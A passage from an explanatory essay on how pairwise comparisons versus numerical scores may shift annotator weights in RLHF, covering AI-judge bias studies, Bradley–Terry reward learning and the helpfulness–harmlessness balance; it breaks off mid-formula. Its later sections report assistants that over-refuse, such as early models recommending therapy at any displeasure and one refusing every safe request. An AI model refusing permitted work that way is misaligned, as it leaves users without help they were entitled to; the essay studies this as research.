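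In one experiment, a judge first chose the better of two answers. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and the judge evaluated the pair again. The rewritten loser won about 35% of the time when the judge compared the two answers directly, but only about 9% of the time when it scored each one separately from 1 to 7. Assertiveness, wordiness and flattery had nearly the same effect.

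A second experiment used pairs of answers designed to deserve the same score. Each prompt contained three formatting instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords, and a program checked that both answers followed them. The judges were told to consider only these instructions. One answer in each pair was again more assertive, wordier or more flattering. When the judges scored the answers separately, they correctly gave both the same score 85–93% of the time. When they compared the answers, they called a tie only 2–7% of the time, although ties were always allowed.

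At first sight, this is the opposite of a prominence effect. The judges' instructions made formatting the primary attribute, so a prominence effect would have given it more weight in comparisons. Instead, a feature that should have had no weight gained influence, which would mean a weight ratio above 1.

But this result could occur without any change in weights. Suppose that in both tasks a judge gives formatting its full weight and assertiveness a tiny one. It might then value two answers that follow every instruction at 6.0 and 6.1, with the more assertive answer slightly higher. The judge picks that answer in a comparison, but gives both a 6 on a scale of whole numbers. Only the comparison looks biased, even though the weights, θ, are the same in both tasks. The same tie-breaking objection applies to Slovic's first experiments.

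The same reasoning applies to the rewritten losers. If the original winner was worth 6.2 and the loser 6.1, a bonus of 0.2 for assertiveness reverses the comparison but leaves both scores at 6. Scores on a coarse scale can thus look robust because the scale hides small differences of any kind. A newer model, o3-mini, did the rewriting, so it may also have improved some answers, which would justify some of the reversals.

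Ties can't explain everything if an assertive answer beats one that is clearly better on the stated criterion. Tripathi and colleagues also gave an assertive tone to answers that broke one, two or all three of the formatting instructions. They report that such features can help weaker answers in comparisons. This part of their study comes closest to testing the prediction, because the primary attribute conflicts with an irrelevant one. How far the result counts against the prediction depends on whether assertiveness gained weight in the comparison or the judges failed to detect the broken instructions, as the smaller ones may have.

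### When comparisons follow the stated criterion more closely

If comparisons are more sensitive to small differences, they should sometimes be better than scores at identifying which answer is stronger on the primary attribute. This happened in *PersEvalBench* (2026), which tests whether AI judges can tell when an assistant appropriately uses what it knows about a user. Five judges saw 403 pairs that each contained one appropriate answer and one with a deliberate error. When they scored the answers separately from 1 to 5, the appropriate one scored higher in 63.0% of pairs and tied in 35.9%. When they compared the two answers directly, they chose the appropriate one 89.0% of the time.

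Breaking the ties by coin toss would raise the scores' result to about 81%, 8 points below the comparisons. If the comparisons matched the scores wherever the scores differed, the judges must have picked the appropriate answer in about 72% of the tied pairs. So the judges could see differences that the five-point scale did not capture. The scores put the flawed answer ahead in only about 1% of pairs.

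Taken alone, these results look like a prominence effect, because the comparisons, more than the scores, favoured the attribute that the judges were supposed to care about. Tripathi and colleagues' results look like the reverse. Both fit a single explanation, which is that a comparison brings out whatever difference there is between two answers. The answers in *PersEvalBench* differed on the stated criterion, so the comparisons followed it. The answers in the formatting experiment differed only in an irrelevant quality, so the comparisons followed that instead. This explanation doesn't require the judges to weigh the qualities differently when they compare answers than when they score them.

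In any future test with people, counting a tie as half a win for each answer will put win rates from coarse scores closer to 50% than those from comparisons. If most people favour the answer that is better on the primary attribute, this difference alone would look like a prominence effect.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models each judge 29 pairs of answers, comparing every pair 50 times and scoring every answer 50 times from 1 to 10. On average, 13.6% of a judge's comparisons went against its own most common verdict, and in one case 56% did. The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan concludes that judges often pick a winner when their own scores give little evidence of a difference.

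That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the data support. Both sets of answers averaged more than 9 out of 10, so the scale had little room to separate them. The statistical test behind the claim was also for an overall difference in scores across all 29 tasks, so it would find none if a judge strongly preferred the first answer in half of the tasks and the second in the rest. For about three tasks in ten, a judge gave the same verdict all 50 times, which would almost never happen if it were choosing at random.

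Yagubyan's study is most useful as a measure of how unstable AI comparisons of similar answers are. One of the judges also favoured whichever answer came first, and rewording the instructions without changing their meaning reversed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested. Part of the 35% reversal rate that Tripathi and colleagues found may likewise be a response to any rewording, rather than to assertiveness or flattery in particular. Yagubyan didn't measure the qualities of the answers, so the study can't show which qualities gained or lost weight.

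The number of ties can even determine which method appears better. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference between comparisons and scores in how well they matched the reference labels. But many of the models gave every reply the same score, which turned all of their pairs into ties. When a model varied its scores, they could be clearly better than its comparisons. For example, when one large Qwen model judged whether replies were coherent, its agreement with the reference labels was 0.35 for scores and 0.25 for comparisons, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

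### Can AI judges stand in for people?

The studies of AI judges have tidier designs than those of people, but they may not settle the question for people. Some of the broad patterns are similar. In Bansal and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5's comparisons and scores disagreed for 58% of pairs, almost the same as the figure for people. In *JudgmentBench*, all eight AI judges, like the lawyers, matched the intended order better when they compared answers than when they used the rubric.

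AI judges and people differ more in the details. GPT-3.5 produced more ties than people in both tasks and fewer outright contradictions, 9% of all pairs against 14%. In *JudgmentBench*, GPT-5.4's ranking of the three quality levels correlated only weakly with the lawyers' ranking, averaging 0.38 for comparisons and 0.20 for rubric scores. The human data also don't show the extreme difference in ties that Tripathi and colleagues found. Bansal and colleagues' crowd workers produced ties 41% of the time with ratings and 31% with comparisons, though the answers they judged weren't designed to be equal.

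Scoring answers separately may also protect people from an assertive tone less than it protects AI judges. Tripathi and colleagues found that assertiveness rarely changed a judge's scores. Yet the crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study, who judged answers one at a time, missed far more factual errors when the tone was assertive. The two tasks differ, because finding a false claim takes more research than counting paragraphs. Still, the crowd workers' results are a reason not to assume that separate scores would make people immune to an assertive tone.

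An AI judge's failures are weak evidence about what a paid annotator does. Several explanations of the prominence effect rely on human motives, such as the wish for a reason that is easy to defend or the discomfort of giving up something important. An AI judge may have picked up similar habits from human writing or from training on human comparisons, but it may also fail in different ways, such as favouring the first answer. A developer who trains on AI feedback should still care about these failures.

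The table sets out how each study bears on the prediction that comparisons favour the primary attribute more than scores do.

| Study | Who judged | What differed | Bearing on the prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bansal and colleagues | Crowd workers and GPT-3.5 | The winner often changed between tasks, for unknown reasons | Cannot test it |
| Wang and colleagues | Paid annotators | Little, but the same people scored first and then chose | Cannot test it as reported |
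| Yang and colleagues | Lawyers and AI judges | Comparisons favoured the better answer more, but it was nearly always the longer one | Cannot test it |
| Broukhim and colleagues | Crowd workers | The winner changed between text and audio | Cannot test it |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Four AI judges | Irrelevant features swayed comparisons more | Opposes it, unless ties are the cause |
| *PersEvalBench* | Five AI judges | Comparisons followed the stated criterion more | Supports it, unless ties are the cause |
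| Yagubyan | Two AI judges | Comparisons named winners despite small gaps in scores | Cannot test it |
| *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* | AI judges | Neither task was consistently better | Cannot test it |

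## What does a reward model learn if comparisons overweight one attribute?

If comparing answers lowers the weight that annotators give the secondary attribute, a reward model trained on those comparisons learns the lower weight. This follows from the Bradley–Terry formula. The effect on the assistant is harder to predict, because it also depends on which answers the assistant can give.

### Why more data does not help

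Let $x$ be an answer's accuracy and $y$ its clarity. Suppose annotators add up the two as in the contingent weighting model, but with some randomness, so that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\Delta x + \theta \Delta y)$$

where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are A's leads over B, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$ is the Bradley–Terry curve, and $\theta$ is clarity's relative weight when people compare.

The expression in brackets equals $(x_A + \theta y_A) - (x_B + \theta y_B)$, so the choices fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with the reward $r = x + \theta y$. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that when some reward fits the choice probabilities exactly, training on unlimited comparisons reproduces those probabilities. Each probability corresponds to a single difference in reward, so the model learns the $\theta$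 of choice, and its rewards can differ from $r$ only by a constant added to all of them.

In the ibuprofen example, answer A leads by 2 points in accuracy and trails by 3 in clarity. If clarity counts 0.8 times as much as accuracy in scores and 0.64 times as much in comparisons, B leads by 0.4 in scores, but A leads by 0.08 in comparisons. A then wins 52% of comparisons. Chance could easily hide such a small lead in 100 comparisons, but after a million the reward model would reliably rank A first, and further comparisons would only make that ranking more certain.

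Noise doesn't change $\theta$ either, as long as it affects all comparisons evenly. If tired annotators respond half as strongly to every difference, the model learns $0.5x + 0.5\theta y$, and clarity's weight relative to accuracy is still $\theta$. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves this for any set of answers. The smaller rewards make the assistant change less during training, but a developer can offset that by weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

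Testing the reward model on new comparisons won't reveal the shift in weights, because the model predicts those comparisons as well as anyone could.

The derivation needs varied pairs. If A always led by 2 points in accuracy and trailed by 3 in clarity, the labels would reflect only the combined result, and the two weights couldn't be separated. In general, the differences between the compared items must together cover every attribute independently (Bower and Balzano, 2020, *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*). A real reward model also has to work out accuracy and clarity from the text. If it can't, or if the choices don't follow the formula, Pukdee and colleagues show that training finds the closest fit averaged over the pairs in the data. The learned weights then depend on which pairs the developer collected.

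Training on ratings would teach the model the $\theta$ of ratings, which Fischer and Hawkins's results place between the $\theta$ of choice and the $\theta$ of matching. A developer who knew the weight ratio could also correct for it, for example by dividing clarity's learned weight by 0.8. *Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that wrongly treating a biased person as merely noisy damaged the inferred reward much more than the bias itself did. But nobody has measured the weight ratio for AI answers.

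### From the reward to the assistant's answers

Training pushes the assistant towards the answers with the highest reward. Accuracy and brevity often conflict because caveats and details take up space. Suppose both run from 0 to 1, and the best answers the assistant can give lie on the quarter circle $x^2 + y^2 = 1$, where $x$ is accuracy and $y$ is now brevity. Near either end of this curve, giving up a little of one quality gains a lot of the other.

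Suppose also that people weight the two equally in matching, so $\theta = 1$ and an answer is worth $x + y$. On the quarter circle, the reward $x + \theta y$ is highest at

$$x = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \theta^2}}, \qquad y = \frac{\theta}{\sqrt{1 + \theta^2}}$$

The table shows where training would take the assistant for different values of $\theta$ in choice.

| θ in choice | Accuracy | Brevity | Loss of value by the matching weights |
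| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | none |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.1% |
| 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.5% |
| 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 3.6% |
| 0.19 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 17.3% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 29.3% |

The weight ratios 0.82, 0.57 and 0.19 come from the engineer, coupon and road-accident problems of Tversky and colleagues. They measure the gap between choice and matching, so the gap between comparing and scoring AI answers is probably smaller.

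At 0.57, brevity falls by 30%, but accuracy rises by 23%, which makes up for most of the loss. Near the best answer, the overall loss grows roughly with the square of the distance moved along the curve, so a small move does almost no harm. Users might therefore notice that answers had become longer well before the overall loss was large.

The result is very different if gaining a point of accuracy always means losing a point of brevity, so that $x + y = 1$. The reward is then $\theta + (1 - \theta)x$, which rises with accuracy whenever $\theta$ is below 1. Even when $\theta$ is 0.99, the answer with full accuracy and no brevity gets the highest reward. If the matching weights are equal, nothing is lost, because every answer on the line is worth 1. But suppose brevity's weight is 1.1 in matching and 10% lower, 0.99, in choice. The best answer by the matching weights has full brevity and is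 worth 1.1, while training leads to full accuracy, which is worth 1, a loss of 9%. On the quarter circle, the same change in weights causes a loss of 0.1%.

In other cases the bias does no harm. If an assistant can cut padding without dropping any facts, accuracy and brevity hardly conflict, and any positive weight on brevity leads to the same answer. The harm therefore depends as much on the shape of the trade-off as on the size of the bias. The shapes used here are hypothetical, and the real one probably varies from prompt to prompt.

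The penalty for drifting also usually keeps training from reaching the highest reward. Under the standard penalty, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. On the straight line with $\theta = 0.9$, if the assistant starts out equally likely to give any answer, average accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.58 with $\beta = 0.1$ and to 0.90 with $\beta = 0.01$. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) argues that errors in combining people's preferences can likewise look minor in the reward model and grow when the assistant trains on it.

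Hong and Bhatia (2022) find in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that small biases can in principle cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but that under reasonable assumptions the error grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of human behaviour. A shift in $\theta$ is a mild case. If $\theta$ falls by 0.1, the reward is off by only a tenth of the brevity score, and any large jump comes from the training that follows.

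### Annotators who put one quality first

Annotators may not weigh accuracy against brevity at all. In three experiments with gambles, Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found that a change in how people combined the information could explain the differences between attractiveness ratings and buying prices, but a change in weights could not. Their experiments did not include choices between gambles, but people might also switch methods when they compare AI answers. For example, they might pick the more accurate answer and consider brevity only if accuracy is tied.

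Labels from such annotators don't reflect the size of any difference. Suppose annotators judge both qualities in whole points from 0 to 10. The reward $x + \theta y$ then reproduces every label for any $\theta$ between 0 and 0.1, because even a 10-point lead in brevity adds less to the reward than 1 point of accuracy. Only pairs that tie on accuracy provide information about brevity. If 5% of pairs tie, the other 95% of labels would be the same whether annotators preferred short answers, long answers or neither.

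Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022) point out in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* that no single reward can represent this rule when the scales allow any value. If the labels are perfectly consistent, widening the gap between two rewards always lowers the Bradley–Terry training penalty a little more, so the size of the gap depends on the training settings. Real annotators misjudge accuracy, which makes their choices less predictable when two responses are close in accuracy and lets the model learn something about the size of accuracy differences. It would still learn almost no weight for brevity, as in the last row of the table.

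A more realistic version of the rule ignores small differences in accuracy, and this can make preferences go round in a circle. Suppose annotators ignore accuracy differences below 1 point and then pick the shorter answer. These three answers have scores out of 10:

| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P | 5.4 | 8 |
| Q | 6.0 | 6 |
| R | 6.6 | 4 |

P beats Q and Q beats R on brevity, but R beats P on accuracy because their accuracy differs by 1.2. These preferences form a cycle, so no set of rewards can rank each winner above its loser. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same reward.

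Hüyük and colleagues designed a method that learns two rewards in order of priority, with a threshold for each. They applied it to about 2.5 million observations of which patients in the United States received a donated liver and which were passed over. Under a single reward, one day of greater need was worth about 1.6 days of extra survival from the transplant, however large the difference in need. The ordered rewards implied that once one patient's need exceeded another's by more than 65 days, no amount of extra survival could outweigh it. A doctor using the single reward would conclude that 105 extra days of survival could offset a 66-day difference in need, which the ordered rewards rule out.

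The ordered version fits the American procedure, in which hospitals receive offers for their sickest patients first and can decline an organ that would benefit the patient too little. In a simulated cancer treatment with known priorities, though, the ordered rewards predicted only modestly more preferences than a single reward did, 92.4% against 89.1%. The gap may be small because people following either rule would make the same choice in most pairs.

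### Annotators with different priorities

A reward model is usually trained on choices from many people, with no record of who made each one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call missing information like this hidden context in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They prove that a Bradley–Terry fit then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average win rate against the others. The proof assumes that annotators compare all pairs equally often and that the model can give each answer any reward.

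Suppose 60% of annotators always put accuracy first, 40% always put brevity first, and all the answers lie on the quarter circle. The more accurate answer gets 60% of the votes in every comparison, so the most accurate answer has the highest Borda count. The assistant learns to aim for full accuracy and no brevity, although 40% of annotators wanted the reverse and a balanced answer might have suited everyone fairly well. The labels show how many annotators put accuracy first, but not how much accuracy or brevity each group would have given up for a compromise.

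Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that don't mention a grant for low-income students. The low-income minority need that information badly, but each of their comparisons counts the same as anyone else's, so the assistant learns to leave it out. They prove that no method can always recover people's average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Numerical scores could recover it if they measured how much each person benefits, which requires people to use the scale in the same way.

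Pairs have an advantage over longer lists, however. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, trained reward models on concise answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. When most annotators preferred the informative answers, the model trained on pairs learned that preference. When annotators instead picked one answer from one concise and three informative ones, the reward model could favour the concise answer even though a large majority preferred an informative one. If 70% of people want an informative answer and divide evenly among the three, each gets about 23%, and the concise one gets 30%.

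Limiting the form of the reward creates further problems. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) reviews a proof that a reward that adds up fixed features, as $x + \theta y$ does, can rank answer B above answer A even when every annotator prefers A. Later work found that somewhat more flexible formulas can fail in the same way, although a balanced selection of comparisons prevents the conflict with unanimous preferences. These are worst cases constructed for proofs. On a real dataset, the method the paper proposes reduced conflicts with majority and unanimous preferences by 16% compared with an ordinary fit, leaving most of them in place.

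### Differences that annotators miss

Annotators may also agree on what matters and still miss it. Xing models this by letting attention vary between comparisons. The less attention a pair gets, the closer its result is to 50%. A near-even split can therefore mean that two answers are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way few people notice.

Suppose A is the best of three answers, B is second and C is last. C's faults are obvious next to B, but A's strengths are hard to spot in any comparison. In one of Xing's examples, with 100 comparisons per pair, A would beat B and C about 60 times each, and B would beat C 88 times. The majority picks the better answer in every pair. But B wins 128 of its 200 comparisons and A only 120, so the reward model ranks B first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of Borda count, under which an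 option can beat every other head-to-head and still lose.

More labels of the same kind don't solve the problem. Xing proves that many combinations of reward, attention and habit, such as a liking for familiar formats, produce the same choice probabilities. Low attention also makes labeling more expensive, since halving attention roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to establish which of two answers is better.

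In Xing's model, attention varies between pairs and not between attributes, so this is not a prominence effect. Inattention to a single attribute would change $\theta$ directly, possibly in the opposite direction to prominence. If annotators give brevity 0.57 times the weight of accuracy but perceive differences in accuracy at half their true size, the model learns $0.5x + 0.57y$. Brevity then counts 1.14 times as much as accuracy, and the assistant becomes too brief if the two should count equally. This seems realistic, given the crowd workers who missed most factual errors. Comparisons could therefore underweight actual accuracy even if they overweight accuracy as people perceive it.

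Bower and Balzano describe another form of selective attention, in which people compare two items only on the features that differ most. They cite a study in which people judged which of two electoral districts had the more compact shape. People chose district A over B every time and B over C 67% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they should almost always have chosen A over C, but they did so only 70% of the time. Bower and Balzano can recover the underlying weights if they know which features people used in each comparison, but developers of AI assistants don't usually record this.

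Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in about 15,000 votes comparing 32 models on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). If a single reward per model explained the votes, circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) would appear only by chance. Circular patterns made up 4.2% of the variation, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). The excess is small, and Xing notes that pooling different prompts and voters could also produce it. A single number per model loses little when ranking whole models. The analysis doesn't show how well one number works for individual answers, and it couldn't detect a constant shift in $\theta$.

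### Which weights are right?

The losses in the table count as losses only if the matching weights are the better guide. On the quarter circle, the comparison is exactly symmetrical, so if we score the answers with a choice weight of 0.57 instead, the balanced answer is 3.6% worse.

One argument for matching is that it makes people consider how much of one quality they would give up for more of the other. An assistant makes the same tradeoff whenever it leaves out a detail to save space. Pairwise choice lets annotators avoid thinking about that tradeoff. If they favour accuracy because it is easy to defend, or because they need to break a tie, the extra weight helps them more than it helps the user, who never sees the rejected answer.

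But choosing is familiar, while few people have to state how short an answer must be to make up for a missing fact. Responses to a matching task also depend on which value the researcher leaves blank. If the task-goal hypothesis of *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* is right, matching is not a neutral baseline, because the goal of matching affects the weights too. Comparing answers may even serve the user better when the second answer exposes an error that would otherwise go unnoticed, although this is an argument for better information, not for a lower $\theta$.

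People may also have no prior weights to recover. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* describes the view that people often construct their preferences while answering. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this view to human feedback for AI in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They argue that genuine preferences should stay stable over time and across equivalent wordings, and that constructed ones carry only a partial signal. In their analysis of two datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. However, a weight can be stable within each task and still differ between tasks, as seems to have happened with Slovic's students. Removing inconsistent annotators would not remove such a difference.

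If neither task reveals the true weights, what a developer should do depends on why they ask annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: applying the developer's own standards to new cases, providing evidence about some fact, and deciding on behalf of the public. A developer who wants annotators to apply the developer's standards can set $\theta$ and correct labels that depart from it. If annotators provide evidence about accuracy, the better task is the one in which they find more of the errors. If they represent the public, the developer needs a procedure that people would accept as fair, and could ask annotators directly how much each quality should count.

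Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing the annotator role that suits each. For example, people who can check the facts would judge accuracy, and the developer or a representative group would decide how much extra length greater accuracy justifies. That seems more defensible than letting the question format set the weight, but it requires separate judgments of each quality, which an ordinary comparison doesn't provide.

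## What would this do to the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness?

The prominence effect could make an assistant refuse too many requests or too few. Compared with scores, pairwise choices should favour safer answers if annotators consider avoiding harm most important, and more helpful answers if they put helpfulness first. Both predictions assume that annotators make one overall choice in which the two qualities conflict, but several leading developers have avoided asking for that choice.

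### Two opposite predictions

Suppose a user asks how to destroy a wasps' nest. One answer explains how to use a strong insecticide, which someone could misuse. The other declines and recommends a pest controller. On scales from 0 to 10, the refusal scores 2 points higher for harmlessness and 5 points lower for helpfulness. The answers tie overall if one point of helpfulness counts as much as 0.4 points of harmlessness.

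An annotator who values a point of helpfulness at 0.45 when scoring responses gives the instructions a higher score than the refusal. If harmlessness is the primary attribute and the weight ratio is 0.82, as in the production-engineer problem, that value drops to 0.37 when the annotator compares the two responses, so they pick the refusal. An assistant trained on many such choices would refuse more often.

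In the medical experiments, most people chose the safer of two treatments they had called equally good. Annotators may favor refusals in the same way, because a refusal seems to remove the risk completely. Choosing a refusal is also easy to defend, since nobody can blame an annotator for dangerous instructions that the assistant never gave.

Now suppose that annotators put helpfulness first, as OpenAI told its annotators to do when they labelled training data for InstructGPT. An annotator who counts a point of harmlessness as 2.8 points of helpfulness when scoring responses prefers the refusal. With the same ratio, that annotator counts a point of harmlessness as only 2.3 points when comparing them, and picks the instructions.

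Comparisons can also underweight harm because people don't notice it. A refusal is obvious, but recognising a dangerous detail may take expertise. People can miss even simple faults. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Anthropic's crowd workers often preferred answers with broken web links. An assistant trained on choices that overlook harm would become less safe, but the cause would be poor detection rather than a prominence effect.

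Both predictions could be right, but for different requests. Annotators may put safety first when a question mentions explosives and helpfulness first when it concerns a tax return. An assistant trained on their choices could then be too cautious about alarming topics and not cautious enough about harms that look ordinary.

### Asking about help and harm separately

Bai and colleagues had crowd workers hold two kinds of conversation with a model. In one, the workers asked for help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest of two answers at each turn. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer. Each comparison was about either helpfulness or harm, so workers did not have to weigh one against the other. Some may have done so anyway, because Bai and colleagues let them define both terms themselves.

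The helpfulness and harmlessness labels conflict strongly. Reward models trained only on helpfulness labels did much worse than chance at predicting harmlessness labels, and vice versa. Large models trained on a mixture did well on both. Bai and colleagues suggest that such a model may first identify the type of conversation and then score the answer by the standard for that type.

If so, the labels contain no information about how much help would justify a given amount of harm. For a borderline request, such as the one about wasps, the reward depends on whether the model groups it with ordinary requests for help or with attempts to provoke harm. The developers influence this through their choice of data. The main dataset contained about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. Bai and colleagues also tried giving errors on the harmlessness comparisons up to ten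 times as much weight. This lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in their smallest model but by 1.5% in their largest, so the choice of weight mattered less for bigger models.

Many early versions of the assistant were still far too cautious, recommending therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. A prominence effect between helpfulness and harmlessness probably did not cause this, because the workers were not asked to weigh the two in a single choice.

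Bai and colleagues blame the data and the training. An assistant can earn a very high harmlessness score by saying it can't answer, and this is easier to learn than being helpful. The workers had also picked the more harmful answer each time, so their labels showed what to avoid but not what a good reply to a dangerous request looks like. Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by including more requests for ordinary help in the reinforcement learning stage.

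They proposed that workers in future pick the best reply to a harmful request, so that the assistant could learn to explain the danger or talk the user out of the plan. This would bring back the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, because a worker comparing a blunt refusal with a longer explanation would have to consider both how much the explanation helps and whether it reveals too much.

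Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) instead kept human comparisons for helpfulness and used AI feedback for harmlessness, so human annotators had even less opportunity to set the balance between the two.

### One overall label against two separate ones

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) also separated the two qualities, but collected both judgments on the same answers. Annotators marked each answer as safe or unsafe after checking 14 categories of harm. They then ranked answers to the same prompt once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed reply should rank higher on helpfulness and a refusal higher on harmlessness.

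The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness labels. A cost above zero means that the answer is probably harmful. The assistant's training then tries to achieve the highest average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. In effect, it maximises

$$R - \lambda C$$

where $R$ is the reward, $C$ is the cost and $\lambda$ is the weight on harm. While the average cost is above the limit, the training procedure raises $\lambda$. Once the cost is below the limit, it lowers $\lambda$ again, which leaves more room for helpfulness. The developers choose the limit, and the annotators' overall preferences play no part in setting $\lambda$.

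After three rounds of this training, the share of harmful answers to the test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%, and human evaluators also found the assistant more helpful. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed values of $\lambda$, from 0.01 to 100, and none worked as well. Very high and very low values improved one quality but worsened the other.

Fixed weights are also a problem because, under the Bradley–Terry formula, a score difference reflects how consistently annotators choose, not how much is at stake. If 88% of annotators find answer A more helpful and 73% find answer B more harmless, A leads by 2 in helpfulness and B leads by 1 in harmlessness. With equal weights, A wins, although nobody has decided that its extra help justifies the risk. The safe and unsafe labels in Safe RLHF partly address this by making zero on the cost scale the boundary between safe and unsafe answers.

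Dai and colleagues also collected a single overall preference for each pair of answers from their first round and trained an assistant on these preferences in the conventional way. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing how a single choice affects the balance. The assistant became noticeably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

If overall choices had strongly overweighted harm, we would expect the opposite result. This result is consistent with annotators putting helpfulness first or overlooking some of the harm. But Dai and colleagues changed the training method as well as the labels. Safe RLHF had an explicit limit on harm and extra information about which answers were unsafe, so it might have produced a safer assistant even if the overall labels had weighed the two qualities perfectly. The researchers also didn't ask annotators which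 quality they considered more important, and nobody gave the answers overall scores, so the experiment can't provide a weight ratio.

Annotators agreed with one another on 69.0% of helpfulness judgments and 66.5% of safety judgments, but only 61.7% of overall preferences. If they had all simply picked the safer answer, or all picked the more helpful one, their overall agreement should have been about as high as their agreement on that attribute. The lower figure suggests that they resolved conflicts between helpfulness and safety in different ways, though an overall judgment may also be harder to make reliably.

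Asking separate questions about helpfulness and harmlessness also causes problems. Crowd workers struggled to keep the two apart, and the researchers had to write guides explaining the distinction. A worker who thinks a reply is dangerous may be reluctant to call it helpful, even when told to ignore the danger.

In the follow-up *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a model trained on separate preferences did better on both qualities than one trained on single preferences. The two models again differed in training method as well as labels. Safe RLHF also limits only average harm, and it doesn't formally guarantee that the finished assistant will stay within that limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) extends the method to address this.

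### Putting safety first by rule

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. It trained the helpfulness model on all of its helpfulness data and an equal amount of other data, including safety comparisons. It trained the safety model on 90% safety comparisons, including some from Anthropic, and 10% helpfulness comparisons.

Meta used a safety threshold to combine the two models. When an answer's safety score fell below it, that score replaced the helpfulness score, so extra helpfulness could not make up for low safety. An annotator who always puts safety first would produce similar labels. Someone who studied only the finished assistant might mistake this deliberate rule for a prominence effect.

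In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI turned a written policy into a reward. They divided requests into those the assistant should answer, those it should refuse briefly, and those it should refuse sympathetically, such as messages about self-harm. A language model estimated whether simple statements, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user", were true of each answer. The researchers combined these estimates into a weighted score and added it to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. They fitted the weights so that the ideal answer under the policy would rank highest. Under this system, refusing a safe request directly lowers the assistant's reward.

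For comparison, they trained another assistant on human safety labels. Human evaluators then judged the answers of three assistants:

| Safety training | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The assistant trained on human safety labels refused about 15% of safe requests. However, its annotators rated four answers to each prompt from 1 to 7, and the researchers turned the ratings into pairs, so the annotators never made an overall choice between two answers. Ratings can also show the prominence effect, especially when people see several options together. But these annotators had detailed guidelines on which score each kind of answer deserved, which left them less freedom to apply their own weights.

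An earlier version of the assistant refused every safe request in the evaluation. Mu and colleagues traced this to missing examples: the data included a low-rated refusal for only a third of the safe prompts. As a result, refusals appeared as good answers three times as often as bad ones, and the reward model scored needless refusals almost as high as helpful answers. The safety data had this effect even though it made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. The researchers then replaced one of the weaker answers to each safe prompt with a refusal and trained a new assistant. This version, which is the one in the table, no longer refused every safe request.

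This case shows that an assistant's behaviour can be a poor guide to its annotators' priorities. The refusals seemed to reflect an extreme preference for safety, but the researchers greatly reduced them by adding bad refusals to the data, without asking annotators to weigh anything differently.

### How the balance is set now

OpenAI has since changed how it wants its models to handle risky requests. Older models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a training method, used for GPT-5, based on whether the answer is safe. When a request has both legitimate and harmful uses, the assistant should give as much help as the safety policy allows. If it has to refuse, it should explain why and suggest an alternative.

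Two reward models each score an answer from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness ($h$) and one for safety ($s$). The reward is their product:

$$r = h \times s$$

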